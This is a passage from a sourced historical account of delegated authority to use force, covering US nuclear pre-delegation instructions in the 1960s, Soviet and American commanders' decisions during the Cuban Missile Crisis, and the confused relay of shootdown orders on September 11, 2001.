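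Whether a lock enforced the ban on sub-delegation depended on who had the number that opened it. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, including the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case the bomb would be as ready for use as it was without a lock. If only the theater commander had the number, a major could not arm the bomb without him. But the lock would not restrain the theater commander, whom the president had to trust under pre-delegation.

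The order also left out many of the forces that mattered most. It did not apply to South Korea or the rest of the Pacific, where Ellsberg had found the authority spreading. It also did not apply to Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles in the United States, which by most accounts got comparable controls only in the 1970s. Wiesner's program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon whose small size presented a special problem. Kennedy's choice included bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but the navy generally kept its weapons at sea without such locks. Capture was unlikely there, and a submarine might be unable to receive a code.

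### Johnson's denial

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, came to share Bundy's doubts. In January 1963 he told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He thought only the president should decide to respond, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. According to the National Security Archive, he nonetheless recommended in March 1964 that Johnson approve the updated instructions, now code-named "Furtherance".

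Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found notes of Johnson's briefing by the Joint Chiefs on 4 March. According to the notes, commanders who could not reach the president were to turn to the vice president, and if there was none, the power passed to McNamara. The instructions told commanders to seek a decision from the president or the person "empowered to act in his stead". There was no vice president in 1964, and the speaker of the House was next in line by law, so the White House seems to have had the wrong person in mind.

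Six months later, during the presidential campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, after his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject. Eisenhower knew the denial was false. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower brought "charges of deception", but Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive. On 23 September Bundy wrote his summary of the four situations for Johnson.

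The secrecy also kept the instructions from people whose job was to find faults in the command system. Burr reports that even those who wrote top secret government studies of how communications might fail could not freely discuss the advance authorizations. They therefore could not properly ask whether the instructions would work in that emergency, the one for which the president had written them.

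Burr suggests a 1983 article by the historian David Rosenberg was perhaps the first published reference to the instructions. Newspapers had reported Ellsberg's claim six years earlier, but it was a former official's recollection, and outsiders could check little of it.

### The revision of October 1968

Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, proposed changes to the instructions in September 1968 and brought them to Johnson on 14 October, during a day of meetings about Vietnam. The discussion fills less than a page of the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*, taken by a White House aide. Clifford explained that the instructions dealt with the release of nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found", and he recommended three changes.

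- The former orders prescribed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. The new ones would direct the response at one country or the other and allow it to be limited, since the attack might be small or accidental.
- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, where the existing plan called for nuclear ones.
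- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. Burr identifies the second as a summary of American nuclear agreements with foreign countries.

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the change essential and said the old version "was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended approval, and all the service chiefs who spoke agreed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk probably missed the discussion, since the president's diary has him arriving about an hour later. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

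The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* appeared in its official history in 2002. Censors had removed all three changes but left in Rostow's remark, so readers could learn that something about the nuclear instructions had been dangerous, but not what it was. The changes stayed secret for another ten years.

The second change dealt with the danger Bundy had described in 1961. Burr calls it a step toward a policy of no first use, though it bound only commanders acting without a president. The president could still order first use. The first change made a small attack less likely to lead to catastrophe, but it also gave the commander more to decide, because if he could not reach Washington he would have to work out which country had attacked and whether the attack was deliberate.

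The new orders also set out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if any of the four commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities, including the one in the Pacific, was dead or out of reach. Washington had thus provided in writing for at least one kind of transfer, though replacing a missing commander is narrower than the spread to fleets and bases that Ellsberg described.

### Bundy's summary and Clifford's account

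Clifford's description of the old orders is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary. According to Bundy, a commander could launch a strategic attack on the Soviet Union only after a nuclear attack on the United States, and none of the four situations automatically included an attack on China.

The war plan may explain why Clifford described a full attack on both the Soviet Union and China. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan included China in its attack on the Soviet bloc. A later version let the president withhold strikes on a particular country, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not tell commanders to spare China in the president's absence. Bundy's "strategic attack" on the Soviet Union might therefore have meant a full attack on both countries in practice.

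The notes are less clear about conventional attack. Burr reads them to mean that even a conventional attack would have set off the full strike on both countries. Clifford's first point does refer to an attack without calling it nuclear. But he discussed conventional attack separately, and there he said only that the existing response was nuclear. That could also describe Bundy's fourth situation, in which a commander could use nuclear weapons against forces that were overwhelming his own. If so, Clifford was withdrawing an old permission to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

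It is also unclear how much freedom the commander had. Bundy described a standing permission to act, but according to the notes, the old orders "ordered" a full response, which would be closer to an automatic trigger that operated through a general. The aide may have compressed what Clifford said. The instructions may also have changed after 1964, since officials exchanged papers about them from 1965 to 1967. Censors have removed most of the 1964 text, and Burr could not establish which plan Clifford meant.

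### Later practice

Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's incoming national security adviser. Burr found no record of whether Nixon kept or changed the instructions. In 1977 Ellsberg had heard that Nixon renewed them with modifications, but did not know what President Carter had done. By 2017 he was saying that Carter and Reagan had delegated too. Studies by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, also indicate that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s.

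The record is even thinner after the Cold War. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements of pre-delegation remained. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record still did not show whether it had survived in some form or had been replaced by plans to keep a lawful successor to the president alive. A president could have withdrawn or renewed the authority in the 1990s without the public learning of it. An official denial would not settle the question, because Johnson denied the authority while his instructions were in force.

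## Delegated authority and local restraint in the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and imposed a naval blockade. On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. During those two weeks an American and a Soviet general each pressed for freedom to use nuclear weapons, and their superiors refused. Two other Soviet generals shot down a U-2 without permission.

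### General Gerhart and the defense of Florida

General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, already had authority to use nuclear weapons under the 1956 air-defense authorization. But American air-defense planners had not expected bombers from the south, and Soviet Il-28s based in Cuba could now reach the southeastern states. Florida had no antiaircraft missiles. On 24 October Gerhart ordered a mobile battalion of Nike-Hercules, the Army's nuclear-capable antiaircraft missile, to travel by train from Texas to the Miami area.

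The rules of engagement in the Atlantic commander's war plan for Cuba allowed only conventional explosives around Florida. Gerhart objected in a cable to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since published by the National Security Archive. He thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" against bombers from Cuba, and he asked whether the Atlantic plan had changed the nuclear authority he already held. He also pointed out that Nike-Hercules units in most places had no conventional warheads.

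The Joint Chiefs replied that the defenses around Florida were to be non-nuclear. Officers could use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft only if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. A hostile bomber over Miami was no longer enough, because it might be part of a local fight over Cuba. The officer also needed news from outside his area. He would have had to get that news while bombers were approaching, and then judge for himself how many incidents made a pattern.

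The Chiefs do not seem to have known how few conventional warheads they had. Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, on duty in their war room, asked subordinates whether Gerhart's claim was true. According to the war-room journal for 31 October, it was mostly true, and 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. Those 68 warheads across the country were fewer than the 72 conventional missiles carried by the single battalion bound for Florida. That battalion's crews could not have broken the restriction in Florida because they had no nuclear warheads. If the Chiefs had tried to extend the restriction to the rest of the country, most batteries would have had almost nothing they were allowed to fire. A headquarters can narrow an authorization by cable within hours, but the narrower rule is usable only if the right weapons are already in place.

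Kennedy had a similar worry about American nuclear missiles abroad. History News Network quotes a conversation in which he asked Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, for a new order forbidding crews to fire them without his personal authorization. If the United States attacked Cuba, Kennedy said, "a reprisal may come on these." Nitze answered that the Joint Chiefs considered the existing instructions sufficient and objected to sending new ones. Kennedy insisted. He had some reason to, because a Soviet reprisal might have looked like the major assault on forces overseas that Eisenhower's instructions covered.

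### What General Pliyev could do with his nuclear weapons

General Issa Pliyev commanded almost 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2013), his forces had 98 tactical nuclear warheads in addition to the ballistic missiles that the U-2 had photographed. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and 6 were bombs for Il-28s. American intelligence did not detect any of these warheads. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense during the crisis, was shocked to learn about them at a conference in Havana 30 years later.

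Pliyev's main orders came from Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov. Their *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962) reserved the decision to commit the troops to combat for the Soviet government. The ballistic missiles could fire only on a signal from Moscow. The cruise-missile regiment in eastern Cuba needed a signal from the General Staff to strike the American naval base at Guantánamo. The order distributed the Lunas among the infantry regiments but did not specify who could release their warheads.

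A separate draft, also dated 8 September, would have filled that gap by letting Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if he could not contact Moscow. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, adds that all other means of defense must first have proved insufficient. Eisenhower's rules for forces overseas were similar, but as far as the released text shows, they did not require commanders to exhaust their conventional weapons first.

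Malinovsky never signed the draft, and Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no authority to order nuclear use at any time during the crisis. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said at the 1992 Havana conference that Malinovsky had given permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. The National Security Archive suspects that Malinovsky wanted to delegate the authority but Khrushchev had not approved.

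The Soviet leadership discussed the question again on the night of 22 October, while waiting for Kennedy's speech. According to the meeting notes, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Khrushchev considered using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing while holding back the strategic missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. He then ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but the order excluded the ballistic-missile division and all nuclear warheads. The discussion is easier to understand if Pliyev did not yet have the authority, or if Khrushchev did not know about whatever Malinovsky had told the commanders.

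On 26 October, by Kramer's account, Pliyev told Moscow he had decided to move nuclear warheads closer to the missiles. He asked for approval, and for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Moscow refused both requests. On 27 October, Malinovsky (1962) wrote to him in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. The telegram listed missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, so the ban clearly covered tactical weapons as well as the strategic force.

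The National Security Archive treats this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, arguing that Moscow would hardly have worried so much about officers who had never received permission. But the telegram fits Kramer's version at least as well, because Pliyev had just asked, and the word "confirm" suggests that Moscow was repeating an earlier ban. Kramer's version is also based more on cables sent during the crisis, while Gribkov's is based on an unsigned paper and what officers remembered decades later. Malinovsky may have given some oral permission in the summer, but if so, his written orders had withdrawn it before the most dangerous day.

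The ban depended on obedience because Pliyev's tactical weapons had no coded locks, although crews kept the warheads apart from the missiles and he would have needed cooperation throughout the chain of command. An American invasion would have severely tested that obedience, since it would probably have cut communications and threatened to overrun the launchers. The National Security Archive believes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired nuclear weapons in their first salvo. Doing so would have violated their written orders, and nobody can check the prediction. It is still disturbing, because on 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended a major air strike for Monday the 29th and an invasion seven days later, without knowing that the warheads were there.

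### Who ordered the U-2 shot down on 27 October

Pliyev had much more freedom with his antiaircraft missiles. The signed order of 8 September gave him the authority to decide when the air defenses went into action. It also required them not to permit foreign aircraft to enter Cuban airspace, which, read literally, covered every American reconnaissance flight over Cuba.

The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, bases his account on the recollections of the Soviet officers involved. On the evening of 26 October, Pliyev reported to Moscow that he would use all his antiaircraft weapons if American planes struck Soviet positions, and Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved. The notes of the Soviet leadership's meeting on 27 October, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, show that the leaders affirmed a proposal from Pliyev, probably this one. Pliyev's troops spent the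 night waiting for an attack that did not come, and at about eight in the morning he ordered them to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly.

Soviet radar picked up Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 at 9:12. He flew over Cuba for more than an hour, photographing missile sites that the Soviet troops had worked hard to conceal. Regimental commanders demanded permission to shoot, and a duty officer passed the demand to Pliyev's bunker near Havana. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest after a sleepless night, so his deputy for air defense, General Stepan Grechko, was on duty in his place.

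At about ten o'clock Leonid Garbuz, another of Pliyev's deputies, arrived. The radar operator warned that the plane would be back at Guantánamo in five minutes. Both generals knew that Pliyev had forbidden anyone to fire on American planes without his direct order. Grechko decided to shoot anyway and told Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it." The plane then vanished from the radar screens, but nobody canceled the order. When it reappeared a few minutes later, a missile battalion in eastern Cuba fired twice and killed Anderson.

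Grechko's only claim to engagement authority was that Pliyev, who held it, was absent. Communications had not failed, and it is unclear whether anyone tried to wake Pliyev. The five-minute limit was real, but it was the time left before the photographs would leave Cuba, not before a bomb would fall. The two deputies had been given an attack as the condition for firing, but they acted on one they found more pressing, the loss of secrets. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) gave the photographs as the reason for the shot. It named neither deputy and did not mention that anyone had broken an order.

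Malinovsky told Pliyev the next day that he had been "too hasty", since an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging. In a later telegram that day, he barred Pliyev from sending up fighters, in addition to an order not to use the type of missile that had hit Anderson's plane. Moscow thus removed nearly all of Pliyev's discretion to act against American reconnaissance planes, but only after a Soviet unit had killed a pilot.

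According to Kramer, Khrushchev at first believed that Castro had ordered the shot. His aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that he was seriously alarmed to learn that a Soviet officer had given the order. Plokhy argues that fear of losing control of his troops was a key reason Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's secret offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. If that is right, two generals' disobedience helped to end the crisis, although they could not have foreseen it.

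### The reprisal Kennedy put off

The United States had planned its response to an attack on a U-2. According to the JFK Library's record of a meeting on 23 October, Kennedy expected his advisers to recommend an immediate attack on the most likely missile site if hostile action hit a U-2. He delegated the decision to McNamara in case he himself was unavailable. Eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy such sites within two hours, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*. Kennedy or McNamara still had to order the attack.

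When news of the shootdown reached the White House on 27 October, Kennedy and McNamara were in the same room, so the delegation never took effect. Both assumed that the Soviet government had ordered it. Kennedy called it an escalation and could not reconcile it with the letters he was receiving from Khrushchev, and McNamara told him, "I do not know how to interpret it." An automatic trigger would have set off retaliation against the Soviet government for a shootdown it had forbidden.

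McNamara recommended that if the Soviets fired on the next day's flights, American planes should attack the sites responsible. According to a second JFK Library record, Kennedy ordered the flights to go without fighter escort and put off deciding how to respond if they were fired on. He also held back a night reconnaissance mission, which officials later called off, according to the State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962). By nine that evening he was leaning toward force. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) reports him saying that American aircraft should destroy the missile sites in Cuba if the Soviets fired again the next day and Washington knew the result of the UN secretary-general's talks with them.

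President Kennedy's restraint was therefore a delay of about a day, which he used to negotiate. His brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, late that night. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Robert warned him the US military wanted to arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire, and that the government would have to agree.

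The Joint Chiefs opposed the small reprisal. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records that their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, asked whether to destroy a single missile site. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, said no, because it would invite retaliation for little gain. Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might launch one of his missiles. Taylor told them that they had favored retaliation on 23 October, though the note-taker thought Taylor was misremembering their position. Earlier that afternoon LeMay and Wheeler had supported an attack on Cuba by Monday at the latest, so they were hardly a force for restraint and preferred to accept the loss of one plane until they could strike everything.

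### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines were also near Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships forced three of them, including B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. They signaled the submarines to surface with small practice charges, which could sound like an attack to the crews inside.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team aboard B-59. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun. In a rage, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard. Savitsky calmed down and surfaced the submarine.

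Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, doubted that Savitsky had ever given such an order. Arkhipov later said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it in the dark and fired near it. A captain could have taken that for an attack and dived to fight. Orlov described a consultation in which Savitsky brought his own anger under control. That account does not require a lone veto by Arkhipov, although popular retellings often describe a formal vote in which he alone refused to launch.

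The physical setting is well established. Savranskaya's *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) draws on eyewitness interviews, Russian publications and declassified documents from both sides. It concludes that unreliable communications and malfunctioning equipment might have prompted commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Savitsky was plausibly one of them. The evidence that he ordered the torpedo made ready is weaker, because it comes mainly from one witness who spoke decades later and whom a fellow commander disputes. The evidence that Arkhipov personally prevented a launch is weaker still. The officers also disagree about what their superiors had permitted before they sailed, so nobody can say with confidence whether firing would have broken an order.

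A story from Okinawa deserves even more caution. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a claim by John Bordne, a former American airman, that nuclear cruise-missile crews on the island were ordered to launch during the crisis. He said the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, stopped them because the alert level was too low for a genuine order. Bassett had died by then, other veterans of the unit denied Bordne's account, and no public document confirms it.

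### Judgment, luck and the cases nobody can study

Kramer finds that Soviet controls held up well. Pliyev asked for more authority, accepted the refusal and left his nuclear weapons alone, which is what a government hopes for when it gives a general weapons without permission to use them. But this restraint came from Moscow, just as American restraint came from the Joint Chiefs, who narrowed an authority that Gerhart wanted to keep. Kramer thinks that officers in Cuba, whose own lives were in danger, would naturally tend to overreact. In the clearest case of officers in the field acting on their own judgment, Grechko and Garbuz chose to fire. B-59 would be the best evidence that local judgment prevented a war, but the testimony about it is the least reliable.

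McNamara later said that luck had prevented nuclear war, and much of what happened on 27 October supports him. On the day Anderson died, another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Far East. Officials in Washington feared that Moscow would mistake the flight for the last reconnaissance before a strike. The United States never invaded Cuba, so Pliyev's obedience was not tested. Kennedy was available when the news about Anderson arrived, and he and Khrushchev reached an agreement before another shootdown could force Kennedy to retaliate.

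Luck and judgment can both have played a part, though. Chance put Arkhipov on B-59 rather than another submarine, but if Orlov is right, Arkhipov used judgment once there. Pliyev's illness was also chance, and it left the decision to a deputy who chose to shoot. A system that depends on a sensible person being present at the right moment relies on both luck and judgment, so better training would address only part of the problem.

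The bigger problem is that the surviving record overstates how reliable restraint was. Suppose ten officers each face a crisis, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly firing a nuclear weapon. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A perfect record across ten crises is therefore compatible with a high risk in each one.

Now suppose that any mistake would have led to a war that no historians survived. Anyone able to study the ten cases would then find ten examples of restraint, whether the risk each time had been one in ten or one in a thousand, and they could not tell from the record which it was. In reality, one nuclear torpedo fired at sea might not have led to a general war, and survivors could have counted it as a failure. The absence of any such failure is therefore some evidence of restraint, but less than it appears.

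The way people remember near misses adds to the bias. An officer who refused to fire can tell the story later, or his shipmates may, while there is no record of an officer who would have fired on a mistaken report but never received one. This is one reason to be careful with the accounts of B-59 and Okinawa, whose drama depends on somebody having held back.

This problem is smaller in the case of Anderson's death. The failure destroyed one aircraft and killed one man, so the people responsible survived to describe it, as did the records of their orders. Grechko may have felt freer to break a rule about a conventional missile than one about a nuclear missile. Even so, he was a senior officer who knew the rule, had a telephone and was not under attack, and he broke it within a few hours of Pliyev's order to fire only if attacked.

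## The shootdown orders of September 11, 2001

Unlike General Grechko in Cuba, who fired without permission, American air-defense officers on the morning of September 11, 2001, received permission to fire and did not pass it on to their pilots. Nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers had seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry that reported in 2004, used radar data, logs and tapes to reconstruct the morning. According to its timeline, Vice President Dick Cheney ordered fighters to engage United 93 at least seven minutes after it had crashed.

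### The hijacking rules before 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, had a procedure for getting military help with a hijacking. The pilot would tell a controller by radio or set the plane's transponder, which transmits its identity, to code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command center for an escort, and the center would ask the office of the secretary of defense for approval. If that office agreed, the order would go through NORAD to a fighter base.

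*The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), an Air Force history of the attacks, lists the escort's three tasks: follow the plane, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue. The fighters were to stay five miles behind, and the orders did not mention shooting. The commander of one fighter base recalled a standing joke that the escort's real purpose was "plotting the wreckage".

Officers understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order them to shoot down an airliner. In the 1950s, the general in charge of American air defense had been able to fire a nuclear weapon at a hostile bomber without calling anyone. Major James Fox, who directed the weapons controllers at NORAD's northeastern sector, described a further limit to the Commission's staff (Brown, *Memorandum for the Record*, 2003). He said the sector could order fighters into the air but needed approval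 from above NORAD to intercept a flight that had begun inside the United States, because the military regarded such interceptions as law enforcement.

The procedure assumed that the crew would still be flying the plane and that the hijackers would want to land alive. Those assumptions had held in February 1993, when a man with a starter's pistol forced a Lufthansa airliner to fly from Europe to New York. The White House opposed using the sector's fighters and agreed only hours later. Colonel Robert Marr, who worked at the sector then and commanded it in 2001, recalled that it took more than six hours to get a fighter behind the plane. The delay did no harm because the flight was long and the hijacker surrendered, but the whole attack in 2001 lasted 109 minutes.

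NORAD had run exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons, but those aircraft came from abroad, which left time to identify them and launch fighters.

### How much warning the air defenders had

American 11 stopped answering its controller at 8:14. The controller treated this as a radio failure until about 8:25, when he heard a hijacker's voice on the frequency. FAA headquarters began the hijack procedure but did not ask the Pentagon for fighters. Managers in Boston bypassed the chain of command and reached the military's northeastern air defense sector, in Rome, New York, just before 8:38.

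Marr then called Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's region for the continental United States. Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". There was little risk in not waiting for the secretary of defense's approval, because Arnold was only launching fighters, which he could call back. Two F-15s took off from Otis, on Cape Cod, about six minutes after American 11 hit the North Tower.

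| Flight | When the sector learned of the problem | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40, North Tower | Just under 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03:11, South Tower | About 11 seconds |
| American 77 | 9:34, as missing, not hijacked | 9:37:46, Pentagon | Under 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03:11, Pennsylvania | None |

By the Commission's count, the sector had no advance warning of the last three planes. It heard about American 77 only by chance, when it called an FAA center to ask about a different plane. Two minutes later it learned that an unidentified aircraft was a few miles from the White House, which left one or two minutes to react.

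By then the sector had launched three F-16s from Langley, in Virginia, because the FAA had reported at 9:21 that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. That plane had already crashed. A misunderstanding about their flight plan sent the fighters east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

The FAA had much longer to deal with United 93. Headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had taken the plane. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command center told them that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 the command center asked headquarters whether to think about launching aircraft. The official who answered did not know, and added that "everybody just left the room".

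Cleveland's air traffic controllers followed procedure and left the request for fighters to FAA headquarters, which never asked the military for help with United 93, so Cleveland got none. Boston's controllers had earlier ignored the procedure and got two fighters into the air, though too late.

### From the vice president to the northeastern sector

Cheney reached the conference room of the shelter under the White House shortly before 10:00. He said he then called President Bush, who was aboard Air Force One, to discuss what the pilots over Washington should do if a plane refused to turn away. According to Cheney, Bush agreed that they could shoot. Bush also remembered such a conversation. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled hearing Cheney tell the president that the pilots were "going to want to know what to do", and then say "Yes sir". Cheney's military aide believed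 the call took place but had not heard what the two men said.

No document confirms this call. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were both taking notes nearby, and neither wrote it down. The Commission pointed out that the records are incomplete.

Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed at once, and agreed again a few minutes later when the aide put the plane at 60 miles. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania. The Secret Service was relying on a display of the plane's projected path, which continued toward Washington after the crash.

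Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard Cheney discuss the order with Bush earlier, and he suggested that Cheney call the president to confirm it. A log shows the call at 10:18. At 10:20 Bush's press secretary wrote down that the president had authorized a shootdown if necessary.

Whether the call happened matters because the vice president is not normally in the chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the military commander. Cheney was either passing on a presidential decision or giving the order himself, with the president approving it within about ten minutes. The recollections of Rice and the aide are fair evidence for the call, but Bush and Cheney had reason to prefer that version, and Bolten's suggestion would have been less necessary if everyone in the room had known about the call.

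An officer at the White House relayed the order to the Pentagon's conference call several times between 10:14 and 10:19, by the Commission's estimate. The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record* (2003), a preliminary staff paper, collects the log entries that followed. The unlocking condition changes from one entry to the next:

- 10:12: pilots may shoot if they can confirm that the aircraft is hijacked.
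- 10:16: they may engage any aircraft heading for Washington without authorization.
- 10:25: they are to shoot if the aircraft gets too close to the White House.
- 10:31: they may intercept "tracks of interest" and shoot if these do not respond.
- 10:42: the clearance is for saving lives on the ground when an aircraft does not respond.

A lost private pilot with a broken radio would have been safe under the 10:12 wording but could have been a target under the wording of 10:16 or 10:31. Some of the variation may come from the log keepers, but lower-ranking officers had only these versions to work from. Meanwhile, Arnold's headquarters told a western sector at 10:16 and 10:26 that peacetime rules still applied.

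The people who would normally have checked the wording were away from their command centers. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, had gone to help with the rescue outside the Pentagon and did not reach its command center until shortly before 10:30. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, was on his way to his operations center in Colorado. He told the Commission that the order had already been passed down the chain of command by the time he arrived.

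At 10:31 Arnold had his staff send the order over NORAD's messaging system, which is how the northeastern sector learned of it. When a supervisor read it out, controllers answered that the director of operations was "saying no". Marr told the Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Fox and the mission commander, Major Kevin Nasypany, did not pass it on either, because they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, carry it out.

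Their doubts were reasonable. The FAA had ordered every plane in the country to land, so about 4,500 aircraft were changing course that morning. The message included no guidance on how a pilot should tell a hijacked airliner from one whose crew was busy or had lost its radio. The more serious failure was that officials in Washington did not learn that the sector had held the order back. At 10:39, although the pilots had not fired at anything, Cheney assured Rumsfeld that they had their instructions and said he understood that "they've already taken a couple of aircraft out".

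### The pilots from Langley and Andrews

Shortly after 10:10, as the Langley pilots were arriving over Washington, Nasypany told them that they had "negative clearance to shoot". Their only orders about other aircraft were to "ID type and tail", which the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* explained as identifying a plane and following it. Nobody had told them about the hijackings, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, the pilot thought a Russian cruise missile had hit it.

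Other fighters came from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland, outside NORAD's control. General David Wherley, who commanded the Air National Guard wing there, had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted planes in the air. He contacted the Service, and an agent with a phone at each ear relayed instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. The instructions were to protect the White House and "take out" any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this into the military term "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. The pilots who took off from 10:42 onward flew under that rule.

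For some time, two groups of armed fighters were circling the same city, but only one had permission to shoot. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about the Andrews fighters. The Commission found no evidence that anyone at NORAD headquarters or in the Pentagon's command center knew of them that morning either. If a hijacked plane had approached at 10:50, whether it was shot down could have depended on which fighters reached it first.

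Cheney's order went down the military chain as far as the sector, where officers did not pass it to their pilots because they controlled fighters for a living and could see what it left out. The order reached other pilots through the Secret Service. No such officer handled it between the White House and Wherley, so he had to supply the missing rule himself, and he chose a permissive one. As a result, the pilots with the broadest permission were those whose orders had passed through the fewest military checks.

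NORAD's own pilots eventually got permission to engage. Miles Kara, who had served on the Commission's staff, reviewed the sector's recordings for his article *9-11*. At about 11:06, Captain Brian Nagel told the leader of a flight from Syracuse, New York, that he could engage an aircraft over Pittsburgh if it ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it and kept heading threateningly toward the city. By then, new presidential guidance gave pilots a sequence of steps to follow before firing.

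| Time | Event | Minutes after United 93 crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | The sector learns of the hijacking | 4 |
| Shortly after 10:10 | Nasypany tells the Langley pilots not to shoot | 7 or more |
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney gives his first authorization | 7–12 |
| 10:14–10:19 | The White House relays it to the Pentagon conference | 11–16 |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush to confirm | 15 |
| 10:31 | Arnold's message reaches the sector | 28 |
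| 10:42 | Andrews pilots begin taking off "weapons free" | 39 |
| About 11:06 | The Syracuse pilots receive clearance | 63 |

### When General Eberhart could have given the order

In August 2003, Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste asked where it was written that the authority to order a shootdown belonged to the president. The people his staff consulted doubted that it was in any statute and thought the most likely place to find it was the National Security Council's files.

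The staff concluded that Eberhart himself had clear authority by 10:46, when the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs declared DEFCON 3, a step up in military readiness. This brought into force NORAD's "transition" rules, which provided emergency authority to declare aircraft hostile, and to order fire if an attack was under way.

Eberhart may have had the authority much earlier. NORAD's peacetime rules let its commander declare a force hostile and order an engagement, and the definition of a hostile force included civilians and terrorists who had committed a hostile act. He could also declare an air defense emergency at any alert level, which would bring wartime rules into effect. A sector commander could do the same for his own area, so in principle even Marr could have activated the authority to shoot. According to a Pentagon log, Eberhart was not declaring an "Air Defense Event" at 9:40,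 because the FAA's reports of hijackings conflicted.

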